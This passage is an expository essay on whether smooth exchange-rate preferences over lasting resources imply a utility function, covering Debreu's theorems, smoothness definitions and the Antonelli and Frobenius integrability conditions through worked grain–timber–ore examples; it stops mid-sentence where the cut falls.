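# Do smooth preferences over lasting resources make an agent a utility maximiser?

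## Resources, trades and what a utility function would explain

A utility function assigns a number to each situation an agent could be in, with higher numbers for situations the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers and firms, philosophers use them in theories of rational choice, and writers on AI alignment use them to reason about how artificial agents would behave. Describing agents this way is now so common that it is easy to overlook that it involves an assumption.

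Economists did without utility functions until the 1870s. Hosoya (2024) recounts in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* that earlier writers assumed only that a consumer places a subjective value on each good, which changes with what the consumer already has. The consumer kept trading until their own rate of exchange between two goods matched the market's. In 1871 Carl Menger showed that a consumer who maximises utility fits this older account. The converse fails, because a consumer can have a definite exchange rate for every combination of goods without there being a utility function that produces those rates.

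When resources last and an agent's trading rates change gradually, the conditions for a utility function to describe the agent depend on the number of resources. A utility function always exists for two resources, but for three or more it exists only if a further, demanding condition holds.

### Holdings and exchange rates

Suppose a trader has stores of grain, timber and ore. Its *holding* is the list of amounts it has, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), so (40, 10, 5) means 40 sacks of grain, 10 loads of timber and 5 tonnes of ore. Every amount is positive, and the trader can divide it as finely as it likes. The resources are also *persistent*, meaning that whatever the trader does not trade away stays as it is. If it swaps a load of timber for three sacks of grain and later reverses the swap, it has the same holding as before. Economists often assume from the outset that such a trader has a utility function,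 as *Reaching an equilibrium of prices and holdings of goods* (2023) does for agents who buy and sell directly from one another. Here the question is whether such a function exists.

At each holding the trader puts a marginal value on each resource, meaning the value to it of having slightly more. An *exchange-rate field* is a rule g that lists these marginal values for every holding x. Suppose the rule is

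g(x) = (4/x₁, 3/x₂, 3/x₃).

At (40, 10, 5) this gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). A load of timber is worth three sacks of grain to the trader, and a tonne of ore is worth six sacks, or two loads of timber. The list (1, 3, 6) would describe the same trader equally well, because marginal values have no unit, as Hosoya points out, and only their ratios are meaningful.

The field determines which small trades the trader accepts. A trade is a list v of changes, positive for what the trader receives and negative for what it gives up. Multiplying each change by the marginal value of that resource and adding the results gives g(x)·v. The trader accepts if this total is positive and refuses if it is negative. For example, if the marginal values are (1, 3, 6) and the trader is offered 0.4 sacks of grain for a tenth of a load of timber, the total is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and it accepts. If the offer drops to 0.2 sacks,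 the total is −0.1 and it refuses. The trades have to be small because the rates the trader will accept change as its holdings change. If it had ten loads of timber and began trading them for three sacks each, timber would become too scarce to trade at that rate well before it had given up nine loads.

The rates in this example are *smooth*, meaning they change without jumps or kinks. If the trader's grain grows from 40 sacks to 80 while its other holdings stay the same, the least grain it will accept for a load of timber rises steadily from three sacks to six. There are several grades of smoothness, and results in this field require different ones. Hosoya requires only the local Lipschitz property, which means that near any holding, the change in the marginal values never exceeds some fixed multiple of the change in the holding.

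### A ranking of everything, or a response to the next offer

Saying that this trader has smooth preferences is still ambiguous. In most of economics, preferences are a ranking of all the holdings. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, explain the idea with an imaginary questionnaire in which the agent says, for every pair of alternatives x and y, whether it prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or regards them as equally desirable. A *preference relation* encodes the answers as a single relation, "at least as good as". It must be *complete*, meaning that it compares every pair, and *transitive*, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A trader with a preference relation therefore compares (40, 10, 5) with (3, 900, 70), even if it will never hold anything close to the latter.

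The alternative is to start from the exchange-rate field alone. A trader described this way has only a disposition to accept or refuse small trades from its current holdings. In one part of his analysis, Hosoya supposes that a consumer holding x knows g(x) and nothing more. The consumer can then tell which direction is an improvement, but not where a long series of improvements will lead.

This second starting point assumes less, because every well-behaved ranking yields exchange rates, but not all exchange rates come from a ranking. *Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations* (Rockafellar, 2022) proves the easier direction, from ranking to exchange rates. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, favour more of everything, favour mixtures over extremes, and have no kinks in its indifference surfaces (the sets of equally good holdings).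 Close up, at any positive holding, those surfaces look like parallel planes whose tilt gives the exchange rates. The tilt varies continuously from one holding to the next.

Hosoya shows how to go the other way and derive a comparison of any two holdings, x and v, from the field. The trader starts at x and makes a series of tiny trades at exactly its own rates, none of which is a gain or a loss, using only mixtures of x and v. Eventually it has grain, timber and ore in the same proportions as v. If it then has at least as much of each as v contains, x counts as at least as good as v. The procedure works for every pair, so the resulting relation is complete. But the relation may not be transitive, in which case it is not a preference relation and no utility function represents it.

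The standard definition of smooth preferences hides this difficulty because it assumes a utility function. Richter, Rubinstein and Tóbiás (2026) write in *Differentiability of Preferences without Derivatives* that, in ordinary settings, a preference relation is differentiable if a differentiable utility function can represent it. The question of whether smoothness produces a utility function stays open only if smoothness is defined as a property of the exchange-rate field.

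Transitivity is also a substantial assumption. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 questions comparing nine holiday packages two at a time. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had responded, and only 15 per cent of the responses contained no violations of transitivity. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 possible triples. Some of the inconsistency came from presentation. Two of the packages differed only in the order in which their features were listed, yet a quarter of respondents gave inconsistent answers involving that pair and a third package. Hausman argues in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that slips of this kind no more discredit transitivity than slips in arithmetic discredit addition. This is a fair defence of transitivity as a standard of rationality, but it does not show that any particular agent meets the standard.

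### What a representation theorem does

In mathematics, a *representation* reproduces a structure from one setting inside another. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives rotations of the plane as an example. Each rotation corresponds to a two-by-two matrix, and multiplying the matrices has the same effect as carrying out one rotation after another. A representation theorem about preferences reproduces a ranking inside the number line. It shows that if the ranking meets certain conditions, there is a function u with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. A full statement of the theorem also specifies how far u is unique, meaning which other functions would work equally well.

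A finite list is the simplest case. Suppose the trader considers only five holdings, and ranks them like this:

| Holding (grain, timber, ore) | Place in the ranking | One utility function | Another |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 20, 5) | best | 4 | 10 |
| (40, 10, 5) and (40, 5, 10) | equal second | 3 | 3 |
| (20, 20, 5) | next | 2 | 2 |
| (20, 10, 5) | worst | 1 | 1 |

Osborne and Rubinstein build the utility function from the bottom up. They assign 1 to the holdings that are no better than any other, remove them from the list, assign 2 to the worst of the remainder, and continue until the list is empty. This fails only if some stage has no worst holding, which completeness and transitivity rule out. A list of one holding has a worst member. If every list of a certain length has one, so does any list made by adding a new holding y to a list of that length, whose worst member is x. If y is at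 least as good as x, x is still the worst. If y is worse than x, y is the worst, since everything else is at least as good as x and therefore, by transitivity, at least as good as y. If preferences ran in a cycle, with grain-heavy preferred to timber-heavy, timber-heavy to ore-heavy, and ore-heavy to grain-heavy, none of the three would be the worst.

So when the list is finite, a complete and transitive ranking is enough to guarantee a utility function. It is also necessary, since any two numbers can be compared and their order never forms a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states both directions and adds that the function is unique only up to changes that preserve order. The last two columns of the table are therefore equally good utility functions for this trader. Such a function is *ordinal*, so the size of the gap between two values, such as 3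 and 4 or 3 and 10, has no meaning.

The trader's actual holdings are not a finite list, and the construction breaks down at the first step, because with amounts that can be ever smaller there is no worst holding. Theorems of Gerard Debreu, which add a condition of continuity, fill that gap. For the trader with the field (4/x₁, 3/x₂, 3/x₃), though, one can simply write a utility function down:

u(x) = 4 ln x₁ + 3 ln x₂ + 3 ln x₃.

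The utility function 4 ln x₁ + 3 ln x₂ + 3 ln x₃ increases in grain, timber and ore at the rates 4/x₁, 3/x₂ and 3/x₃, which are the marginal values in the field. The function x₁⁴x₂³x₃³ is also a utility function for this trader. At any given holding, its rates of increase are the same marginal values multiplied by a common factor, so their ratios, and therefore the trader's decisions, are unchanged.

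### "As if"

A utility function would explain the trader's choices in the sense that one formula with three constants yields both its answers to endlessly many possible offers and its comparisons between holdings that no small trade connects. But the theorem does not require the trader to contain the formula. Osborne and Rubinstein state explicitly that describing someone by a utility function does not imply that the person derives their preferences from it. Suppose the trader follows a crude rule of keeping 40 per cent of the value of its stores in grain and 30 per cent each in timber and ore, whatever the market prices. A little calculus shows that this rule always picks the affordable holding with the highest u, so the trader acts *as if* maximising a sum of logarithms, though it may never calculate one.

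Hausman guards against a related confusion by imagining an agent who lists her alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. She then labels the lines with any numbers that increase from bottom to top. These numbers are utilities. They record how she ranks the alternatives, and it would be a mistake to add that she chooses the banana over the apple *because* it has more utility, as though utility were a property of the banana itself.

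Some philosophers go beyond "as if" and read the representation realistically. In the richer setting of gambles, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest that inference to the best explanation favours taking the representation to reveal the beliefs and desires that produce an agent's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) deny that representation theorems can establish what an agent's utilities are, or justify maximising expected utility. The realist reading has some appeal where preferences tightly constrain the representation and it predicts new behaviour well, but even then the argument for it draws on evidence about the agent that the theorem does not supply. The argument is weak for ordinal utility, because many different functions fit the same ranking.

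### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls the trader a utility maximiser may mean any of four things, and they need different premises.

The most modest claim is that some function ranks the agent's holdings. This describes the shape of its preferences, and it follows from the conditions already described, plus continuity where amounts vary continuously.

A further claim is that the trader picks the available holding with the highest value. Hausman lists this separately from completeness and transitivity, as an assumption linking preference to choice, and it depends on what the agent believes is available. In his example, Romeo could still elope with Juliet but takes poison because he thinks she is dead. There is nothing wrong with how Romeo ranks his options, but he does not get the best one available to him.

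Another claim is that the trader ranks gambles by *expected utility*, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. An ordinal function cannot support such averages. The trader might have to choose between (40, 10, 5) for certain and a coin toss between the best and worst holdings in the table. Both sets of numbers represent the same ranking of holdings, but the coin toss averages 2.5 under the first, which is less than the certain holding's 3, and 5.5 under the second, which is more. Choosing between the two sets requires facts about how the trader compares gambles. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem places on those comparisons.

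Finally, "utility maximiser" can mean that the trader pursues a goal over time, such as building up ore for a bridge it intends to finish in ten years. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, another LessWrong post, shows that if rewards can be attached to every step, any behaviour is optimal for some set of rewards, since one can always reward whatever the agent did. The claim therefore has content only if one specifies beforehand what the utility is assigned to, which in the post is the final state. A ranking of present holdings of grain, timber and ore doesn't determine whether the trader cares about any final state.

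## From a consistent ranking to a smooth utility function

On a finite list, a full preference relation was enough to guarantee that the trader has a utility function. When amounts vary continuously, the guarantee also requires *continuity*. Suppose one sequence of holdings converges to x, another converges to y, and every member of the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second. Continuity requires that x then be at least as good as y. Border (2019), in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, proves that this is equivalent to a condition that is easier to picture: if x is strictly better than y, then every holding close enough to x is strictly better than every holding close enough to y.

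Debreu proved in 1954 that completeness, transitivity and continuity are together sufficient for a ranking to have a continuous utility function. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) states his theorem in both directions: a complete and transitive ranking of holdings has such a function if and only if the ranking is continuous. A continuous function yields a continuous ranking because weak inequalities between numbers still hold in the limit. Building a continuous function from a continuous ranking is harder.

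### Measuring holdings against a balanced one

There is a short proof for rankings in which more is better, meaning that the trader prefers x to y whenever x contains more of every resource. A holding is *balanced* if it has the same number of units of each resource, like (9, 9, 9). A larger balanced holding is always better than a smaller one, so balanced holdings can serve as a scale. The utility of any holding x is the number t for which the trader considers (t, t, t) as good as x.

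Suppose a trader ranks holdings by the product x₁x₂x₃ and has 11 sacks of grain, 10 loads of timber and 9 tonnes of ore. The balanced holding (9, 9, 9) is worse than this and (11, 11, 11) is better, so some balanced holding (t, t, t) between them is exactly as good. Its product t³ must equal 11 × 10 × 9 = 990, so t is about 9.97. The trader in the previous section, with marginal values (4/x₁, 3/x₂, 3/x₃), would consider its holding of (40, 10, 5) equivalent to about 14.14 units of each resource.

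These calculations used a formula that was already a utility function. Border's proof finds the match from the ranking alone:

1. Let m be the smallest amount in the holding x and M the largest. Since more is better and the ranking is continuous, (m, m, m) is no better than x and (M, M, M) is no worse.
2. Consider all the numbers t for which (t, t, t) is at least as good as x. By continuity this set contains its own lower limit, so it has a lowest member, t*.
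3. By completeness, every balanced holding smaller than (t*, t*, t*) is worse than x. These holdings come as close as one likes to (t*, t*, t*), so by continuity (t*, t*, t*) is no better than x. It is also at least as good as x, so the two are equally good.
4. No other balanced holding matches x, because any other is larger or smaller in every resource, and therefore better or worse.

Let u(x) = t*. If u(x) is at least u(y), the balanced match for x is at least as good as the balanced match for y, so by transitivity x is at least as good as y. The converse follows in the same way, so u represents the ranking. It is also continuous, because the holdings with utility of at least t are those at least as good as (t, t, t), and that set includes its boundary. The proof does not assume smoothness.

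### A ranking that no function represents

The theorem is false without continuity. Consider a trader with only grain and timber that cares about grain above all and uses timber only to break ties. It prefers (5.01, 1) to (5, 1000), and (5, 2) to (5, 1). This ranking is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way. It is complete and transitive, and more is always better, but it is not continuous. The holdings (5.1, 1), (5.01, 1), (5.001, 1) and so on are all better than (5, 2), but they approach (5, 1), which is worse than (5, 2).

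The diagonal construction fails here because no balanced holding (t, t) is exactly as good as (5, 2). A balanced holding is worse than (5, 2) if t is less than 5, and better if t is 5 or more.

Border uses a counting argument to show that no other construction would work either. Suppose there were a utility function u. For any amount of grain a, the trader prefers (a, 2) to (a, 1), so there is a gap on the number line between u(a, 1) and u(a, 2). If b is a larger amount of grain, the gap for b lies entirely above the gap for a. Every gap contains a fraction, so each possible amount of grain would have a fraction of its own. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions, so u cannot exist.

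This trader's preferences are coherent. If grain came only in whole sacks and the trader always had fewer than 1,000 loads of timber, the function 1,000 × grain + timber would represent its ranking. The problem arises only because grain is infinitely divisible and no amount of timber can make up for losing any grain. An agent with a positive marginal value for both resources is different because it will always trade a small enough amount of grain for some amount of timber.

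Debreu's theorem does not assume that more is better, and continuity also allows a proof without that assumption. The holdings whose amounts are fractions can be listed as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. If x is better than y, continuity ensures that some listed holding is worse than x and better than y. Let r₁ have a weight of 1/2, r₂ a weight of 1/4, r₃ a weight of 1/8, and so on, and let u(x) be the total weight of the listed holdings that are worse than x. If x is better than y, u(x) includes every weight in u(y) and at least one more, so u represents the ranking. This function may have jumps, and the proof of Debreu's theorem includes a further step to remove them.

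### How much the numbers mean

Balanced holdings were an arbitrary choice of scale. Rockafellar shows that any holding e with positive amounts can be used instead. The utility of x is then the number t for which t copies of e are as good as x. For the trader that ranks by the product, changing e from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1) changes all the utilities but not their order.

| Holding (grain, timber, ore) | Yardstick (1, 1, 1) | Yardstick (2, 1, 1) | Product |
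|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) and (20, 10, 5) | 10 | 7.94 | 1,000 |
| (11, 10, 9) | 9.97 | 7.91 | 990 |
| (12, 10, 8) | 9.86 | 7.83 | 960 |

As on a finite list, if u is a utility function and θ is any strictly increasing function, then θ(u(x)) is also a utility function for the same ranking. Conversely, any two continuous utility functions for the same ranking are related in this way. Let u be the function built with the yardstick e, and let w be any other. The trader regards x as exactly as good as u(x) copies of e, so w must assign both the same number. If θ(t) is the number that w assigns to t copies of e, then w(x) = θ(u(x)). In the table, θ cubes the (1, 1, 1) column to give the product column.

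Fixing the utility scale more tightly requires more information about the agent. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (Hosoya, 2021) studies one possible source, which Franz Alt proposed in 1936. Alt's agent can also compare improvements, for example by judging whether moving from y to x is a bigger gain than moving from w to z. If these comparisons are continuous and satisfy two consistency conditions, they can be represented by differences in a utility function that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

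Rockafellar also reaches a scale that is unique except for its zero and unit, but without comparing improvements. He shows that if a ranking is smooth enough and favours mixtures strongly enough, it has a "minimally concave" utility function over any closed and bounded region of positive holdings. A concave function's graph never bends upward, and all the other concave utility functions for the ranking come from bending the minimal one further. Rockafellar concludes that agents can essentially rely on utility with meaningful differences. That seems too strong, because every other scale gives the same ranking of holdings, so choosing the least bent function adds no information about what the trader prefers.

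### When is a ranking smooth?

Because any increasing transformation is allowed, even the most regular ranking has some utility functions that aren't smooth. Hosoya gives an example with two resources. Let v = √(x₁x₂), and define u as v − 1 when v is at most 1 and as (v − 1)/2 when v is larger. The function u has a kink wherever x₁x₂ = 1, because its slope halves there, but it ranks holdings exactly as v does, and v has no kinks. If the trader can also compare improvements in Alt's sense, and u represents those comparisons, the kink reflects its preferences. But if the trader only ranks holdings, the kink results from the choice of utility function, which is why the standard definition of a smooth ranking requires only that *some* utility function be smooth.

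If u is a smooth utility function, then (u − 1)³ is another smooth utility function for the same ranking, but all its marginal values are zero wherever u = 1, so they don't determine the trader's exchange rates at those holdings. Theorems in this area therefore usually require a utility function with no *critical points*, meaning no holdings at which every marginal value is zero.

In 1972 Debreu proposed a way to recognise smoothness in the ranking itself. He calls the ranking smooth if the pairs of holdings (x, y) that the trader regards as equally good form a smooth surface, without corners or edges. With three resources each pair consists of six numbers, so the surface lies in six-dimensional space. For the trader that ranks by the product, it is the five-dimensional surface where x₁x₂x₃ = y₁y₂y₃. Smoothness comes in grades. A surface is C¹ if it can be described locally with functions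 whose first derivatives exist and are continuous, C² if their second derivatives also exist and are continuous, and so on.

Debreu's theorem is that this condition is equivalent to having a utility function of the same grade. He published a corrigendum in 1976. Hosoya finds a gap in the original proof and proves the result by following paths within indifference surfaces. Andreu Mas-Colell gave a careful version in 1985, which García de la Sienra (2016) quotes in *Continuously differentiable preferences*. Mas-Colell assumes that every holding has a better one arbitrarily close by and that every indifference surface is in one piece. The ranking then has a Cᵏ utility function with no critical points if and only if the boundary between the pairs (x, y) in which x is better and those in which y is better is a Cᵏ surface.

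Rockafellar disagrees, arguing that smoothness of the set of indifferent pairs is not enough. To exclude *singular* pairs, he adds a condition that limits how fast the set of holdings at least as good as x can shift as x changes. A pair of equally good holdings x and y is singular if, when the trader takes a small step up from x, the step up from y that keeps them equally good is vanishingly small by comparison. He constructs a ranking in which the holding e = (1, 1) forms a singular pair with every other holding on its indifference curve.

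But that ranking does not satisfy Debreu's condition. The ratio between matching steps is one when e is paired with itself, but zero when e is paired with any other holding on the curve, however close. This jump means the set of indifferent pairs is not smooth. More generally, if the set is smooth, the ratio is close to one for neighbouring holdings. If an indifference surface is also in one piece, a chain of neighbouring holdings connects any two holdings on it. The ratio for that pair is the product of the ratios along the chain, which is positive, so the pair cannot be singular. The indifference surfaces of the rankings Rockafellar considers are all in one piece, so his extra condition appears to be redundant.

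### Weaker definitions

Debreu's condition concerns pairs of holdings because it has to cover how neighbouring indifference surfaces fit together, as well as the shape of each one. Later definitions cover only the shape of each surface. Neilson (1991) calls a ranking *weakly smooth* if each of its indifference surfaces is smooth by itself.

Rubinstein (2006) calls a direction an improvement at x if the trader gains by moving any sufficiently small distance that way. The ranking is differentiable at x if there is a list of values p such that the improvements are exactly the directions v for which p·v is positive. The trader in the previous section used the same rule, with g(x) in place of p, to decide which small trades to accept. Rubinstein's definition therefore requires a ranking to have an exchange-rate field, but places no condition on any utility function.

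Diasakos and Gerasimou (2022), in *Preference Conditions for Invertible Demand Functions*, prove that the two definitions are equivalent for continuous rankings in which more of anything is better and a mixture of two equally good holdings is better than either. They also show that such a ranking meets both definitions if and only if the trader would choose each holding at exactly one set of relative prices and its choices vary continuously as prices change.

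Both definitions are weaker than Debreu's, as an example from Diasakos and Gerasimou shows. The trader has two resources, with x₁ greater than 2e (about 5.44, where e is now the base of natural logarithms) and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its utility function is

u(x) = ln x₁ + ln x₂, if x₁x₂ ≤ e,

u(x) = ln x₁ / (1 − ln x₂), if x₁x₂ > e.

Both formulas give 1 on the curve x₁x₂ = e, which is an indifference curve. Below it, a small amount of the first resource is worth x₂/x₁ times as much of the second. Above it, the rate is x₂/x₁ divided by u. Since u = 1 on the curve, the two rates are equal there. Every indifference curve is smooth, and the ranking is differentiable in Rubinstein's sense.

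The utility function, however, has a kink along the curve. As the trader's holdings cross the curve from below, both marginal values suddenly fall by a factor of ln x₁, which is about 1.79 where x₁ = 6 and 3.00 where x₁ = 20. No increasing transformation can smooth out this kink. Utility equals 1 everywhere on the curve, so a transformation multiplies all the marginal values just below it by one number and all those just above it by another. To remove the kink, the second number would have to be about 1.79 times the first where x₁ = 6 and 3.00 times the first where x₁ = 20.

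Diasakos and Gerasimou conclude that no utility function for this ranking is differentiable on the curve. That is slightly too strong, because (u − 1)³ is differentiable there, with marginal values of zero. Their example does prove that every differentiable utility function for the ranking has critical points along the whole curve, so the trader's exchange rates there can't be calculated from marginal values, even though the trader clearly has them.

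### What has to fit together

Rockafellar identifies what is missing in cases like this by comparing multiples of holdings. For any two holdings x and y and each number r, he finds the number s for which r copies of x are exactly as good as s copies of y. For the trader that ranks by the product, with x = (11, 10, 9) and y = (1, 1, 1), s is always about 9.97 times r. He proves that the kink-free rankings from which he derived exchange rates have a C¹ utility function with positive marginal values if and only if the rate of change of s with respect to r always exists and varies continuously with r and x. A C² utility function requires these rates of change, and the tilt of the indifference surfaces, to be continuously differentiable.

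He also shows that this condition does not follow from his other assumptions. In his example with two resources, every indifference curve is a straight line. The lines below (1, 1) are parallel, but above it they grow steadily steeper. Suppose the slope starts to steepen at a rate of 1.5 per unit. The points (1, 1) and (0.2, 1.8) lie on the same line, and shrinking either by 1 per cent is equally bad. But enlarging (1, 1) by 1 per cent is as good as enlarging (0.2, 1.8) by about 1.6 per cent. So although every line is straight, the spacing between lines changes abruptly at the line through (1, 1), and by different amounts at different points along it.

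García de la Sienra criticises Debreu's and Mas-Colell's conditions because it is unclear what must be true of a consumer for the set of indifferent pairs to be a smooth surface, whereas other assumptions about preferences describe something recognisable about the agent. He thinks the condition requires comparing distances in satisfaction with distances between holdings, which a ranking alone cannot express. He is right that the conditions are opaque, but a ranking is enough, because Rockafellar's version uses only the trader's judgments that certain multiples of holdings are equally good.

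For many agents, the definitions agree. Diasakos and Gerasimou prove that Rubinstein's definition, Neilson's definition and the existence of a C¹ utility function are equivalent, under their other assumptions, for rankings that are *homothetic*, meaning that multiplying two holdings by the same number never changes which is better. The trader with marginal values (4/x₁, 3/x₂, 3/x₃) has a ranking of this kind. The definitions also agree if a ranking's exchange rates are continuously differentiable. If we then move from any holding to a balanced one along an indifference surface, the end point depends differentiably on the starting point, so the diagonal construction produces a differentiable function. The exchange rates in both examples above are continuous but have kinks.

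Richter and colleagues loosen the definition of differentiable preferences in another way, so that it applies even to indivisible goods, where small changes are impossible. Their definition uses a set of basic orderings, such as ranking job candidates by research or by teaching. At each alternative that is not among the best, there must be exactly one basic ordering for which every improvement is a move up and every move down is a deterioration. On ordinary spaces, this covers all the standard differentiable rankings in which more of everything is better and mixtures are preferred to extremes, but it also admits some rankings that are not continuous. In one example, the agent cares only about the first quantity until it rises above zero, and from then on only about the second. This agent has a utility function, but not a continuous one, so differentiability in this sense does not guarantee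 the continuity that Debreu's theorem requires.

### What smoothness adds

On this route, completeness, transitivity and continuity produce the utility function, and smoothness only gives it well-defined marginal values. In a second example from Diasakos and Gerasimou, a trader with two resources has the utility function x₁^⅔x₂^⅓ when x₁ is at most x₂, and x₁^⅓x₂^⅔ otherwise. The function is continuous and the ranking is homothetic, but every indifference curve has a corner where the amounts are equal. At (10, 10), the trader will give up a little of either resource only for more than twice as much of the other. It turns down small trades at any rate in between, so it has no single exchange rate there even though it has a utility function. It refuses these trades because it prefers what it has, whereas an agent with an incomplete ranking may refuse because it cannot compare the options.

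Smoothness removes the corners, so if u is differentiable and has no critical points, its marginal values at each holding give the trader's exchange rates. But all the versions of smoothness here start from a ranking, so they assume that the indifference surfaces exist. *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences* (1986) describes one of Debreu's definitions in terms of a *foliation*, a stack of surfaces that fills the space of holdings as pages fill a book. Each stack with a direction of improvement corresponds to one ranking. An exchange-rate field fixes only the tilt of a tiny flat patch at each holding, and with three or more resources the patches may not join up into surfaces.

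## Why exchange rates among three resources may come from no utility function

Economists call the problem of finding a utility function that fits a trader's exchange-rate field, if one exists, the *integrability problem*. Giovanni Antonelli, an Italian engineer, formulated it and stated the condition for solving it in an 1886 monograph (Suda, 2007, *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*). According to the HET Website, a reference on the history of economic thought, his work remained obscure until Herman Wold and Paul Samuelson revived it in the 1940s. In *The problem of integrability in utility theory*, Samuelson (1950) then linked Antonelli's condition to how a consumer's purchases respond to prices.

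In what follows, x, y and z are the trader's amounts of grain, timber and ore. A utility function u(x, y, z) fits the field g if its rates of increase are in the same proportions as the trader's marginal values at every holding. Written as a list, those rates of increase are the *gradient* of u, or ∇u, so the requirement is

∇u = λg,

where λ is a positive number that can differ from one holding to another. The multiplier is there because only the ratios of marginal values affect the trader's decisions. A similar multiplier appears in thermodynamics, a parallel that *A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian theorem* mentions. The heat a body absorbs depends on the process that takes it from one state to another, but if each small amount of heat in a reversible process is divided by the temperature, the total depends only on the two end states.

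### Two resources

Suppose the trader has only grain and timber. If it repeatedly swaps a little timber for a little grain at exactly its own rate, it neither gains nor loses, and its holdings trace out a curve with slope

dy/dx = −g₁/g₂.

This is an ordinary differential equation. If the rates are smooth, it has a solution through every holding, and each solution is an indifference curve. For example, if the marginal values are (y, 2x), the equation is dy/dx = −y/(2x), and xy² is constant along each solution. The utility function u = xy² gives the same exchange rates, because its gradient (y², 2xy) is y times (y, 2x).

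If timber and grain both have positive marginal value, the curves always produce a utility function. A trader that starts with more timber than grain gains grain and loses timber as it moves along its curve, so it must reach a balanced holding (t, t) before its timber runs out. If it starts with more grain, it reaches one by moving the other way. Let u equal t for every holding on that curve. Curves with different values of t never meet, because only one curve passes through each holding, and a holding with more of both resources lies on a curve with a larger t.

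That argument needs the local Lipschitz property, which guarantees that the solutions are unique. Continuity alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a sack of grain is worth 1 + 2√|x + y − 10| loads of timber to the trader. This rate has no jumps, but its rate of change grows without limit as x + y approaches 10. Starting from (4, 7), the trader can follow the curve y = 10 − x + (5 − x)² to (5, 5), trading at its own rates. Its rate is one for one along the line x + y = 10, so it can then trade along that line to (4, 6). It has lost a load of timber without making a trade that it regards as a loss, so no utility function fits its rates.

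### Two equations for one surface

With three resources, the trader's holdings have to lie on indifference surfaces. Let p = g₁/g₃ be the value of a sack of grain in tonnes of ore, and q = g₂/g₃ the value of a load of timber. If the trader buys grain and timber with ore at its own rates, the ore it has left must satisfy two equations:

∂z/∂x = −p and ∂z/∂y = −q.

The first describes how z changes as the trader buys grain, and the second describes how z changes as it buys timber. A single function z(x, y) has to satisfy both, but such a function may not exist.

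Consider a trader with the field (y, z, x). It values grain more when it has more timber, timber more when it has more ore, and ore more when it has more grain. These values are as smooth as possible. Suppose the trader starts with (10, 10, 10) and wants 12 sacks of grain and 12 loads of timber.

- If it buys the grain first, each sack costs 10/x tonnes of ore, for a total of 10 ln 1.2, or 1.82 tonnes. Timber then costs z/12 tonnes a load, and the trader finishes with 6.92 tonnes of ore.
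- If it buys the timber first, each load costs z/10 tonnes, which leaves 8.19 tonnes. Its larger stock of timber has made grain more valuable to it, so grain now costs 12/x tonnes a sack, and the trader finishes with 6.00 tonnes.

Every trade on both routes is at the trader's own exchange rates, so a utility function would have to assign (12, 12, 6.92) and (12, 12, 6.00) the same value as (10, 10, 10). But the trader always values extra ore, so (12, 12, 6.92) must have a higher value than (12, 12, 6.00), and no utility function fits these exchange rates.

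The order of purchases matters because buying one resource changes the price the trader would pay for the other. Buying timber affects its price for grain directly, since it has more timber, and indirectly, since it has less ore. The total effect per load is

a₁₂ = ∂p/∂y − q ∂p/∂z.

The effect of buying a sack of grain on the price of timber is

a₂₁ = ∂q/∂x − p ∂q/∂z.

If the trader buys small amounts Δx of grain and Δy of timber, it gives up about (a₁₂ − a₂₁)ΔxΔy more ore by buying the timber first than by buying the grain first. The order makes no difference only if a₁₂ = a₂₁. At (10, 10, 10), the trader with the field (y, z, x) has a₁₂ = 0.1 and a₂₁ = −0.2, so buying timber raises the amount of ore it will give for a unit of grain, but buying grain lowers the amount it will give for a unit of timber.

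The numbers aᵢⱼ form the *Antonelli matrix*, which has one row and one column for each resource except the one given in exchange for the others. A utility function can fit the exchange rates only if this matrix is symmetric. With two resources the matrix has only one entry, so it is always symmetric.

### The Frobenius condition

The same condition can be written without singling out ore as the means of payment. The *curl* of g is the list

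(∂g₃/∂y − ∂g₂/∂z, ∂g₁/∂z − ∂g₃/∂x, ∂g₂/∂x − ∂g₁/∂y).

Chiappori and Ekeland (1996), in *Exterior Differential Calculus and Aggregation Theory*, explain these differences with a tiny rectangle. The trader can go from one corner to the opposite corner by changing x and then y, or y and then x. Each route has a total, which is the sum of every change multiplied by the marginal value at that point. The two totals differ by the curl, ∂g₂/∂x − ∂g₁/∂y, times the area of the rectangle. If g is the gradient of a function, both totals equal the change in that function, so the curl is zero.

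The trader's field only has to be proportional to a gradient, however. Suppose ∇u = λg, and the functions are smooth enough to differentiate again. A gradient has zero curl, so

0 = curl(λg) = λ curl g + ∇λ × g.

The cross product ∇λ × g is perpendicular to g. Since λ is positive, curl g must also be perpendicular to g, which means that

g · curl g = 0.

This is the *Frobenius condition*, named after the mathematician Georg Frobenius. It concerns only loops in which the trader is indifferent to each trade. These trades lie in the plane perpendicular to g, and the component of the curl along g measures the discrepancy around small loops in that plane. The curl's other components may reflect only the units in which g expresses marginal values at different holdings.

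The converse also follows from Frobenius's theorem. If the condition holds throughout a neighbourhood, some utility function fits the field near each holding in it. The condition makes the two equations for z compatible, so the order of very small purchases makes no difference. We can divide a large purchase of grain and timber into many small ones, then reverse the order in which the two are bought by swapping neighbouring purchases one pair at a time.

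With n resources, Hosoya writes the condition for every three resources i, j and k:

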